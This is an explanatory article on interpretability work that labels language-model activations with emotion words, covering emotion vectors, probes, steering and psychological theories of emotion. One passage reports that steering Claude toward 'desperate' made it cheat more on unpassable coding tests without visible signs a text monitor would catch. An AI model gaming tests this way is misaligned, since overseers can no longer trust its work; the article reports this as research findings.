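# Human-readable emotion concepts for learned AI models, and how to keep their labels valid during training

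## What does it mean to label a model's internal states with emotion words?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, process text as long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers get stronger or weaker with the emotional content of the text, and researchers have named them "fear", "calm" or "desperate", for example. A human-readable emotion concept is an emotion word that people attach to such a pattern to follow part of what a model is computing. The word does not establish whether the model feels anything. This labelling is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour.

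In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, for example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they built a rule that scores every point in a text. They scored text from a coding session in which the assistant had a limited budget of tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes. Deep into the session, the assistant wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient". There the score named "desperate" rose, and the score named "happy", which had been high on an earlier phrase about the user wanting to continue, fell.

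Few people would call that line desperate if they read it on its own, since any contractor short of time could have said it. The example alone doesn't justify the label, because the researchers went looking for examples like it. They ranked transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios by average score, read the top fifty for each emotion they examined, and wrote up some of the interesting ones. The score may also track time pressure or shortage rather than emotion, since "urgent" and "bankrupt" are among the tokens that the "desperate" pattern most directly promotes in the model's output.

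### From numbers to a score

A neural network is a chain of calculations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, take their values from training. The chain runs in steps called layers. At each layer, and for each token, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running list, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the update in this form:

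h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention term carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each position separately.

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the work on emotion labels assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. A direction that represents one emotion concept is called an emotion vector. Researchers usually compute one by averaging activations over texts about that emotion and subtracting an average for other emotions.

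Scoring a text against the vector takes only a little geometry. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, give the formula

z = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h is the text's activation averaged over its tokens, v is the emotion vector and ‖v‖ is the vector's length. Imagine a toy model with only two numbers per activation and a "fear" vector of (3, 4), which has length 5. A text with activation (2, 1) scores (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. A text with activation (−4, 3) scores zero: its numbers are bigger, but they lie at right angles to "fear". A rule like this, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is a linear probe. Researchers can also fit the weights statistically, from examples that someone has already labelled.

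The same vector can be used to change a model's activations as well as measure them. Adding one unit of the toy "fear" direction, (0.6, 0.8), to the activation (2, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), and the score rises from 2 to 3. Steering means doing this inside a model while it runs and observing what happens to its output.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to act as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. A copy saved at any point during training is a checkpoint. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotion concepts are already useful to a model in pretraining, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and the model has to account for that difference to predict the text well.

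### Four things the word "emotion" can mean

People who argue about emotions in language models are often talking about different things. The most modest thing they might mean is that a model represents the concept of an emotion. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. A model with a concept of desperation processes an eviction notice, a failing company and a character begging for more time in partly the same way. It can have this concept without being desperate, just as a reader can understand jealousy in a novel without being jealous.

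An attributed emotion is an emotion concept that the model applies to someone, whether the user, a character in a story, or the assistant itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, an active concept of desperation is not enough to conclude that the model is representing "the assistant is desperate".

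The score on one of Claude's emotion vectors isn't enough to tell who, if anyone, has the emotion. When the assistant read a fictional company's email in a test, Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" score jump at an executive's plea to keep his affair secret, so the desperation was the executive's. They also compared two versions of a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" score was higher when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both, and the researchers attributed the rise to the model's assessment of the situation. They found partly separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, but these follow the turns of the conversation and work much the same for any pair of speakers. In the token-budget case, the score rose on the assistant's own words. That makes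 it reasonable to connect the concept with the assistant's part in the conversation, but it doesn't show that the assistant has a lasting state of its own.

Anyone can check for emotional wording by reading the output, but the wording and the emotion concept can each occur without the other. When a user writes that they are *not* feeling some positive emotion, the score for that emotion is high in the early layers, much as if they had said they were feeling it, and falls to near zero in the later ones. The reverse happened when Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate" on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The assistant cheated more often, but in the transcript they print it shows no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion, so a monitor that read only the text would not have detected the concept.

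The last meaning is felt experience, which Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly say their term "functional emotions" does not imply. They use the term for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by underlying emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the term and argues for a conceptual framework between surface simulation and consciousness. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional" is too strong. For them, an emotion must reorganise how a system processes things, as fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions while the episode lasts, but it doesn't require a body or feelings. They find no such reorganisation in Claude and conclude that the vectors are better described as semantic representations of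 emotion concepts.

That conclusion has little effect on labelling, because both camps accept that the model represents emotion concepts, and this is all a label requires. The experiments provide evidence about represented concepts, attributed emotions and wording, but none of them measures felt experience.

### What a label consists of

An emotion word alone is too loose to test, so "label" here means a word together with a readout rule, which specifies the probe, layer and text position used to decide when the word applies. Sofroniew and colleagues read activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their results. Khan and colleagues, who study two much smaller Qwen models, average activations over a whole text at layer 14 of one and layer 18 of the other. Their "fear" vector points away from the average of seven other emotions, so adding a ninth emotion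 would change it. Two research groups can therefore both report a rise in "fear" while measuring rather different things.

Where in the text emotion scores are measured matters just as much. Sofroniew and colleagues found that scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before a reply begins, correlated at 0.87 with scores across the reply itself. For scores at the end of the user's message, the correlation was only 0.59. The colon is therefore the better place to predict how a reply will sound, while the user's own words are the place to measure the user's emotions.

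Emotion scores also need a stated scale. In the published figure of the token-budget session, the strongest emotion scores in that transcript set the top of the color scale, so "desperate" was high relative to the rest of that session. On a scale set this way, a routine coding session could show the same deep red as a hostage crisis, even if its scores were much lower.

Even a complete readout rule doesn't settle whether the emotion word fits, and philosophers disagree about how much to require. On the weakest view that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement or anxiety. But neither word is a good label for a score that can't distinguish the two. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter test: the activation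 must carry the information, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the activation to be wrong. The use must also be of the right kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which someone could use to mop up spilled milk without using it *as a map*.

A probe shows only that the model's internal states contain the information, as Barez and colleagues and Chalmers both point out. Steering can add evidence that the model uses it. Neither method does much to distinguish between similar meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) illustrates this problem when it asks what makes a representation stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. In the token-budget case, the similar meanings are desperation, urgency and shortage, and telling them apart would require texts in which one occurs without the others.

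### Why people want labels, and two ways to get them wrong

Without words to describe them, a model's internal states are unreadable to people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as lists of numbers that are opaque to a human reader. They built a system that turns activations into sentences, and it helped them diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

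Anthropic's plain-language summary of its Claude study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that a spike in a state labelled "desperation" or "panic" could serve as an early warning and prompt a closer look at the model's output. This general signal might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, because a "desperate" reaction can occur in many situations. The summary also proposes adjusting the model, for instance by teaching it not to associate failing software tests with desperation. Anthropic has already used emotion labels outside research papers. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists emotion probes among the methods of its model welfare assessment.

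All of these uses fail if the label is wrong, and a label can be wrong from the start. This probably happened when Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion, whether or not the speaker showed it. They used dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues held back from training, the probe picked the correct emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Despite this accuracy, the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

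Other labels start out right but become wrong because the model changes, a problem called label drift. Barez and colleagues warn that two checkpoints may organise their numbers differently, so that a probe fitted at one works less well at the other. In the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to the base model and the post-trained model, and found that post-training raised scores such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered "playful" and "enthusiastic". They acknowledge that this comparison assumes the vectors kept their meaning, and they give some evidence for this. Without that assumption, a higher "gloomy" score might reflect either a gloomier assistant or a change in what the vector measures.

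### Where the labels come from

Researchers can take labels from a theory of emotion, using either its categories or a few underlying scales such as valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and look for matching patterns in the model. They can also start with the patterns that training has produced, examine them, and then name them. Models other than Claude also have such patterns. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports emotion vectors in nine small models from five families, with steering effects in models as small as 124 million parameters. Programmers can also define labels in advance and write them into the system. For example, a programmer might define "fear" in a game-playing agent as a high predicted chance of losing.

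In practice, the sources mix. The directions in the Claude study came from the model, but people wrote the list of 171 words. The list includes "desperate", "panicked" and "stressed" but not "urgent", so whatever the model was computing about its shrinking token budget could only be labeled with a word already on the list.

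## Which theory of emotion should supply the labels?

Anyone who writes a list of emotion words, as the researchers did for Claude, relies on some idea of what emotions are and how they differ. Psychologists have at least four competing theories and disagree about which words belong on the list, and even whether a label should be a word.

One sentence is enough to compare the theories. In a collection of people's descriptions of events in their own lives, one person wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" and called the emotion fear. If the housemate then dropped the knife, laughed and said it was only a joke, the writer's fear could easily turn into anger.

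| Account | Form of a label | The attack | After the "joke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | A category | Fear | Anger |
| Circumplex | Two coordinates | Very unpleasant, highly aroused | Very unpleasant, highly aroused |
| Appraisal | A profile of judgements | Unpleasant, someone else's doing, outcome uncertain, little control | Unpleasant, someone else's doing, outcome known, more control |
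| Constructed emotion | A category that a community has learned | What English speakers call "fear" | What English speakers call "anger" |

### Categories and coordinates

*An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) defends a scientific version of the everyday view that fear and anger are two different things. Ekman proposes that a small number of emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss, and he concentrates on six: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. Each is a family of related states with a common core. For example, he and a colleague described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Many emotion words would then name variations within a family, such as stronger or weaker forms, so the labels would be the family names. A list of 171 words would have far more entries than there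 are basic emotions.

Ekman gives nine characteristics of basic emotions, and *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) raises the number to at least 12. Several of the original nine concern the body. For example, people across cultures recognise certain facial expressions, other primates have similar ones, and blood goes to the hands in anger but to the large muscles in fear. These bodily characteristics don't help to check a label in a language model, which has no body. The kind of event that sets off an emotion is more useful, because a text can describe it. Ekman cites other psychologists' contrast between anger, in which someone causes the loss of a goal, and fear, in which a person expects to fail to achieve one.

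The most serious objection is that these families may not exist in nature. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist behind the theory of constructed emotion, argues that the evidence doesn't support kinds of emotion with natural boundaries. In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) reply that "basic" has more than one meaning. They see considerable evidence that "anger" and "fear" are basic as concepts. They accept that these everyday categories don't correspond to biologically basic emotions, although some forms of anger and fear may be basic in that sense too. Labels for a language model only need to be basic as concepts.

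In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) uses two scales, pleasure and arousal, and argues that emotion words form a circle when plotted on them. Ekman had once believed that a single scale, from pleasant to unpleasant, could capture the differences among emotions. Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories, such as "excitement" and "distress", and to arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted. With pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°, "excited" was at 48.6° and "miserable" at 188.7°.

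An angle θ on this circle gives a pair of coordinates:

(pleasure, arousal) = (cos θ, sin θ)

On Russell's map of emotion words, with pleasure as the first coordinate and arousal as the second, "excited" is at about (0.66, 0.75) and "miserable" at about (−0.99, −0.15). Russell obtained nearly the same map when other students grouped the words by similarity, and again from direct ratings of pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variation in the others.

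But this map is of little help with the housemate, because it puts "angry" and "afraid" close together. In the sorting task, 21 of the 36 students put "angry" under arousal and 22 put "afraid" under distress, the next category on the circle. The two words are also close together on the maps from the other methods. When Russell analysed how 343 students said they felt that day, two dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variation in their answers. "Angry" and "afraid" belonged to separate dimensions only when he used five, which together accounted for 58.9%.

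Russell responds that the extra dimensions describe something other than the emotion itself. For example, he thinks dominance, or how much in charge a person feels, reflects the causes or consequences of an emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later form of the theory, in which pleasure and arousal make up a raw state called core affect. This state becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and applies a category from their culture. On that reading, we shouldn't expect pleasure and arousal coordinates to distinguish fear from anger. This defends the theory, but it also means that coordinates can't replace emotion words as labels.

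Ekman and Russell also disagree about the boundaries between emotions, which affects how to interpret a probe's scores. Russell found that people placed the same word in several neighbouring categories, so he treats each emotion word as a fuzzy set, to which a state can belong to any degree from 0 to 1. On Russell's view, scores of 0.6 for "afraid" and 0.5 for "angry" could correctly describe the housemate scene. Ekman doesn't think the boundaries between his emotion families are fuzzy, and he would presumably want to know which of the two emotions occurred, or whether both did.

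### What word ratings can show

One big practical advantage of coordinates is that people have already collected them for thousands of words. In Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings and a follow-up by Russell, at least 27 people judged each emotion term on a six-item scale for pleasure and another for arousal, with each item running between two opposite descriptions. A later set, Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), covers 1,034 words, and a 2013 collection covers nearly 14,000. Both include dominance, which should help distinguish fear from anger because an angry person usually feels more in charge than a frightened one. The newer NRC-VAD lexicon has crowdsourced ratings of 44,728 English words.

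Researchers check whether a model's scores for the same words rise and fall with these ratings. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, compared Google's Gemma 2 27B with Russell and Mehrabian's ratings on 45 words and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Sun and colleagues used the much larger NRC-VAD set and a Llama model, and found 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which for arousal is about 45% in Hollowell's study and 5% in Sun and colleagues'.

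The low figure may be partly due to the ratings used for comparison, because raters judged the words in isolation. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, while pleasantness is a more stable part of a word's meaning. "Knife" might be alarming in the housemate's hand and dull in a kitchen catalogue.

A high correlation shows that a model orders words from unpleasant to pleasant roughly as people do, but it's weak evidence that any single label is correct. Suppose a researcher accidentally swapped the names of a model's "fear" and "anger" vectors. Every passage about fear would then get the label "anger", but the correlation would hardly change, because the two words have similar valence and arousal ratings and the swap would move only two of the 45 points, each by a short distance.

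Psychologists also don't fully agree on the shape of the emotion map. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, note that recent work increasingly favours a V over Russell's circle, because intense pleasure and displeasure both tend to come with high arousal. Russell had allowed for something like this, observing that two qualities can be distinct in meaning and still vary together in life, as mental age and weight do. A model whose emotion vectors form a V may therefore have learned which emotional states are common as well as what the words mean.

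### Judgements about the situation

The two housemate scenes differ mainly in how the writer would judge them. Appraisal theorists think that the nature of an emotional reaction depends on how a person evaluates the event (Scherer, 1997). The psychologists Smith and Ellsworth proposed eight dimensions of evaluation: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacles. Scherer proposed a sequence of checks, which the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* arranges in four stages. A person assesses whether an event is relevant, what it implies, whether they can cope with it, and how it fits their own and other people's standards.

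The writer of the knife sentence rated the event 1 out of 5 for pleasantness and 5 out of 5 for another person's responsibility. Those ratings would fit anger just as well as fear, because people who report anger also tend to describe unpleasant events that someone else caused. The two emotions differ in certainty and control. During the attack, the writer doesn't know what will happen and can do little about it. After the "joke", the writer knows what happened and can shout, leave or call the police.

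If we add made-up scores for certainty and control, the fear profile might be (1, 5, 1, 1) and the anger profile (1, 5, 5, 4). The distance between them is zero on the first two judgements and √(4² + 3²) = 5 on all four. A label made of these scores also shows why the emotion word applies, which a bare category doesn't.

Appraisal theorists propose different lists of dimensions. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (Ellsworth and Scherer, 2003) compares four lists, which differ in the names and number of their dimensions. But all four include some version of pleasantness, certainty and agency, and Scherer says the theories developed quite independently, so these shared dimensions are a reasonable place to start.

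A more worrying objection is that much of the evidence comes from people describing emotional events afterwards. Ekman warns that such descriptions could contain a good deal of idealisation and stereotype, so psychologists might be learning what people believe about anger rather than what makes them angry. This would be a serious problem for a theory of human emotion, but it matters less here because a language model learns from what people write, and we would expect it to represent their common beliefs about anger.

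### Do language models use appraisals?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It used crowd-enVENT, the source of the knife sentence, which has 6,800 descriptions of events. For each one, the writer chose one of 13 emotion labels and rated 23 appraisals.

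The models read each description and named the emotion, and the researchers compared only the models' preferences among the 13 labels. The models matched the writers at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for random guessing. For the rest of the study, Tak and colleagues kept only the descriptions that a given model had labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700 for each model. Their results therefore describe how models reach the right answer, and don't cover the ambiguous cases where fear and anger are hardest to separate.

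The researchers first used linear probes to find where the emotion becomes readable. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the probes stopped improving at around layer 10. They then used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from one description into the model's processing of another with a different emotion. If the answer switches to the first description's emotion, the copied activations must affect the answer. Copying the outputs of the attention units worked best in the middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). When the task was to name the first word of the text, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers weren't important merely because the model had to give a one-word answer.

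The researchers tested appraisals by steering only in this smallest model. They trained a separate probe to predict each appraisal rating, which gave them a vector for "pleasantness", another for "other-agency" (whether someone else caused the event), and so on. These vectors overlap, so adding one could also add some of another. To prevent this, Tak and colleagues removed the overlap before steering:

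z = v − Pv

h ← h + β z / ‖z‖

Here v is the appraisal's vector, and Pv is the part that the other appraisal vectors can reproduce. The remainder, z, is unique to that appraisal. The model's activation is h, and β sets the strength of the change. In a toy model where "other-agency" is (3, 4) and the only other appraisal, "pleasantness", is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4). Adding it raises other-agency without changing pleasantness.

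When Tak and colleagues steered the model at layer 9, its answers moved in the directions that appraisal theory predicts. Raising other-agency produced more "anger", and lowering it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness while lowering other-agency produced "pride" and no "joy". Making events both more unpleasant and less predictable increased the share of "fear" answers relative to "anger", which is the most relevant result for the housemate. The researchers chart these shifts without giving percentages. Steering in the early layers produced results that made little psychological sense, and steering in the late layers had little effect.

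This supports the idea that certainty helps to separate fear from anger in a model, although predictability isn't quite the same as knowing how an event will end. The steering experiments didn't cover control, which was the other half of the explanation. Some of the results could also be explained more simply. Angry writers usually blamed someone else, so a probe trained to predict other-agency may partly learn to recognise anger. Removing the vector's overlap with other appraisals doesn't remove its overlap with anger, so steering towards "other-agency" could produce "anger" because the vector already partly represents it. Descriptions in which people blame someone without being angry would help to test this. Tak and colleagues leave open whether the appraisals cause the model's emotion judgements, result from them or merely accompany them.

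### Learned categories and an English word list

Barrett's theory gives culture the largest role. In her view, people construct an instance of fear by applying a learned category to what is happening in and around them. Two instances needn't share a facial expression or a pattern in the brain. The housemate's victim is in an intense, unpleasant state that becomes fear because the victim has that concept. A label would therefore name a category as a particular community uses it. This suits language models in one respect, since a model also learns its emotion categories from a community's use of words.

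Evidence for universal emotions challenges the constructionist view. Ekman reports that people in very different cultures recognise expressions of anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust. He and his colleagues also found the same physiological differences between emotions among the Minangkabau of West Sumatra as in their earlier experiments. A constructionist can reply that people everywhere face threats, losses and insults, and could learn similar categories from them. Ekman accepts that universal expressions don't rule out this kind of shared learning, though he finds it hard to explain a smile that way. The recognition results also have exceptions. In one of the two preliterate cultures that he and his colleagues studied, people didn't distinguish surprised faces from frightened ones.

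Even if communities define the categories, a label can still be wrong for a specified community. If English-speaking readers wouldn't describe a probe's highest-scoring passages as frightening, then "fear" is a bad English label for the probe, whatever the biological basis of fear.

The broad layout of emotions seems to carry over between at least some languages. *Studying affect among the Chinese* (Yik, 2009) reports that for Chinese speakers, with "pleasant" at 0°, "activated" was at 85° and "unpleasant" at 167°, fairly close to the 90° and 180° of a perfect circumplex. Individual words match less neatly. The Spanish word *vergüenza* covers both shame and embarrassment, which Ekman lists as two separate candidates for basic emotions. German speakers often use *Angst* where an English speaker would choose between "fear" and "anxiety". A Spanish text about *vergüenza* might raise a model's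 "ashamed" and "embarrassed" scores together, which someone with only the English list could mistake for a faulty probe.

Some evidence suggests that models connect emotion words across languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that steering Qwen models with emotion vectors produced Chinese words with matching meanings. The vectors evidently aren't tied to English spelling, but this doesn't show that the Chinese and English words cover the same situations.

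Researchers with an English list should therefore treat "fear" as short for "what English-speaking readers call fear", and check it on texts that speakers of other languages wrote themselves. Translations would be a weaker test because the translator has already chosen between the categories. Appraisals could also help. "Does the person know what will happen?" is probably easier to ask in Spanish or Chinese than "Is this fear or anxiety?", and the answers would show where the boundary between emotion words differs between two languages. It therefore makes sense to use categories for the readable labels, coordinates as a rough check on them, and appraisals to distinguish labels with similar coordinates.

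## How is an emotion concept found inside a trained language model?

After listing emotion words, researchers need to find a pattern inside the model for each one. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing its average activations on texts about different emotions. Other researchers have since repeated the procedure on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Turning stories into vectors

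The researchers first had Claude write stories labelled by emotion. For each of the 171 emotion words and each of 100 topics, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. The topics are situations such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" and "A chef receives a harsh review from a food critic". Every emotion has the same 100 topics, with 12 stories on each, so the subject matter should largely cancel out when stories about different emotions are compared.

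The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. If the stories about fear had contained the word "afraid", the resulting vector might have detected little more than that word.

One drawback is that the stories show emotions as Claude portrays them, and Claude's frightened characters may be more obviously frightened than real people. But the stories do match their labels. Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories from the same prompt and judged that 298 of 300 sampled stories clearly depicted the intended emotion. One of the two failures was a "perplexed" character who came across as guilty.

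Next, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging again over all the stories about emotion e gives a list of numbers, u(e). Most of what is in u(e) has nothing to do with e, since every story is a short piece of English fiction about a person with a problem. The researchers therefore subtracted the average over all the emotions:

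m = (u(1) + u(2) + … + u(171)) / 171

d(e) = u(e) − m

This step gives the method its name, difference of means. The researchers found that scores on these vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion, so they added a cleaning step. They recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI for help with, say, some code or a question about geography. Then they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variation in the neutral text, and removed them from every emotion vector:

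v(e) = d(e) − (d(e) · p₁)p₁ − … − (d(e) · p_K)p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the directions from the neutral text, each with length 1. The idea is that anything that varies a lot in unemotional text probably isn't emotion.

Suppose a model has only three numbers per activation and we want to study three emotions. The average of the three story averages is m = (2, 0, 1). In neutral text, only the first number varies, perhaps with how formal the writing is. So p₁ = (1, 0, 0), and cleaning sets the first number of every vector to zero.

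| Emotion | Story average | After subtracting m | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | (3, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Anger | (1, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Calm | (2, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −2) | (0, −2, −2) |

Now take a very formal but unemotional text, such as a tax form, with activation (5, 0, 1). Measured from the average story, it is (5, 0, 1) − (2, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 0). Its "fear" score before cleaning is

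(3×1 + 0×0 + 0×2) / √(1² + 0² + 2²) = 3/√5 ≈ 1.34

The tax form looks frightening because the fear stories happened to be slightly more formal than the others. After cleaning, its score is (3×0 + 0×0 + 0×2)/2 = 0.

Cleaning can also discard useful information. The average fear story scores √5 ≈ 2.24 on the original vector and 2 on the cleaned one, because the procedure removes the stories' formality whether it was an accident or part of how people write about fear. This loss seems to matter little in real models. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for the uncleaned vectors. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' variation and raised their correlation with human valence ratings only from 0.68 to 0.72.

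### First checks on the vectors

This procedure would produce 171 vectors from any 171 sets of texts, so the vectors need testing on text that wasn't used to make them. Sofroniew and colleagues scored a large collection of documents and chat transcripts, read the highest-scoring passages, and found that they illustrated the right emotions.

Hollowell repeated this check on 47,274 documents and got less clear results. The highest-scoring passages generally fit the emotion, but those for "desperate" and "surprised" mostly had no relevant emotion, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), the single highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. In chats where codes had replaced names, for example, the highest-scoring token in "NAME_1 was overjoyed" could be the "1". Random directions scored highest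 on such tokens more often, 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors do favour meaningful words. But their scores are better at finding an emotional passage than at showing which word in it expresses the emotion.

Another check is to see which words a vector makes more likely in the model's output. In its last step, a language model multiplies its activation by a matrix of weights to score every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied the emotion vectors by the same matrix. "Grief", "tears" and "lonely" scored high for "sad", and "panic" and "terror" scored high for "afraid". The top token for "guilty" was "guilt", although the stories about guilt weren't allowed to use the label. The lists were messier in Gemma, where the top tokens for "loving" included "goofy", "tenderness" and the Portuguese word for "hearts".

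Neither check rules out that the vectors respond only to emotional vocabulary. The researchers therefore wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose daughter has just taken her first steps ("happy") and one from a user whose phone is dying during a break-in ("afraid"). The matching vectors had high scores at the colon before Claude's reply. "Loving" was also high for all twelve, probably because Claude tends to prepare a sympathetic answer, so its score would mislead anyone using it to detect affection in users.

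They also varied only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Emotion scores changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The other Tylenol message, from the user who feels great, provides some evidence that the vectors don't just respond to large numbers. At the digit that differed between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, emotion scores showed no clear difference in the early layers. The "terrified" scores differed clearly only in later layers, where the model had combined the dose with the rest of the message.

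### Valence and arousal among the vectors

Researchers usually compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. In the three-number example, the cleaned "fear" vector has a similarity of 0 with "anger" and −0.71 with "calm". In Claude, the vectors for fear and anxiety were similar, as were those for joy and excitement, while those for joy and sadness had a negative similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the 171 vectors into ten groups. It put anger with hostility and frustration, and sadness with grief and melancholy.

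They then applied PCA to the emotion vectors themselves. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Positions on it correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81 for the 45 words that Russell and Mehrabian had also collected ratings for. The second component separated excited or outraged states from serene and reflective ones, and correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.66.

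Nobody built valence or arousal into the procedure, so this is real agreement with Russell's map of emotion words. But the first component accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the vectors, and the second for about a seventh. More than half of the variation lies in other directions, which must account for much of the separation between emotions that are close together on Russell's map, such as fear and anger.

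Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result very surprising. They expect a much simpler language-processing system would show a similar structure if given the same stories, or even just the emotion words. They treat the two axes as a sanity check, because if joy and terror had ended up side by side, something would have gone wrong.

### Other ways to find emotion concepts

Difference of means gives one direction per emotion. Other methods start from different material and produce different things.

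| Method | What researchers supply | What they obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Texts grouped by emotion | One direction per emotion |
| Supervised classifier | Texts with emotion labels | A boundary between emotions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of ordinary text, then emotion words | A set of small features for each emotion |
| Circuit analysis | Emotion directions and a way to switch parts off | The parts of the network that produce each direction |
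| Valence–arousal fit | Emotion vectors and ratings of emotion words | Two axes shared by all emotions |

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. To separate fear from anger, for instance, logistic regression chooses weights w and a constant b so that

P(fear) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for activations h from texts about fear, and close to 0 for those from texts about anger. The weights make up a direction, but not usually the same one as a difference of means. A difference of means includes every way in which the two groups differ, in proportion to its size. A classifier concentrates on whatever separates the examples most reliably, which might be something small and irrelevant. This makes it good at sorting more examples of the same kind and riskier elsewhere, as with the probe for hidden emotions that did well on its test dialogues and then picked out unemotional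 passages in ordinary documents.

Choi and Weber measured distances between emotions using GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on a model's activations and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance, since emotions it often confuses must lie close together. They drew a map from these distances and compared it with people's valence and arousal ratings. The map matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

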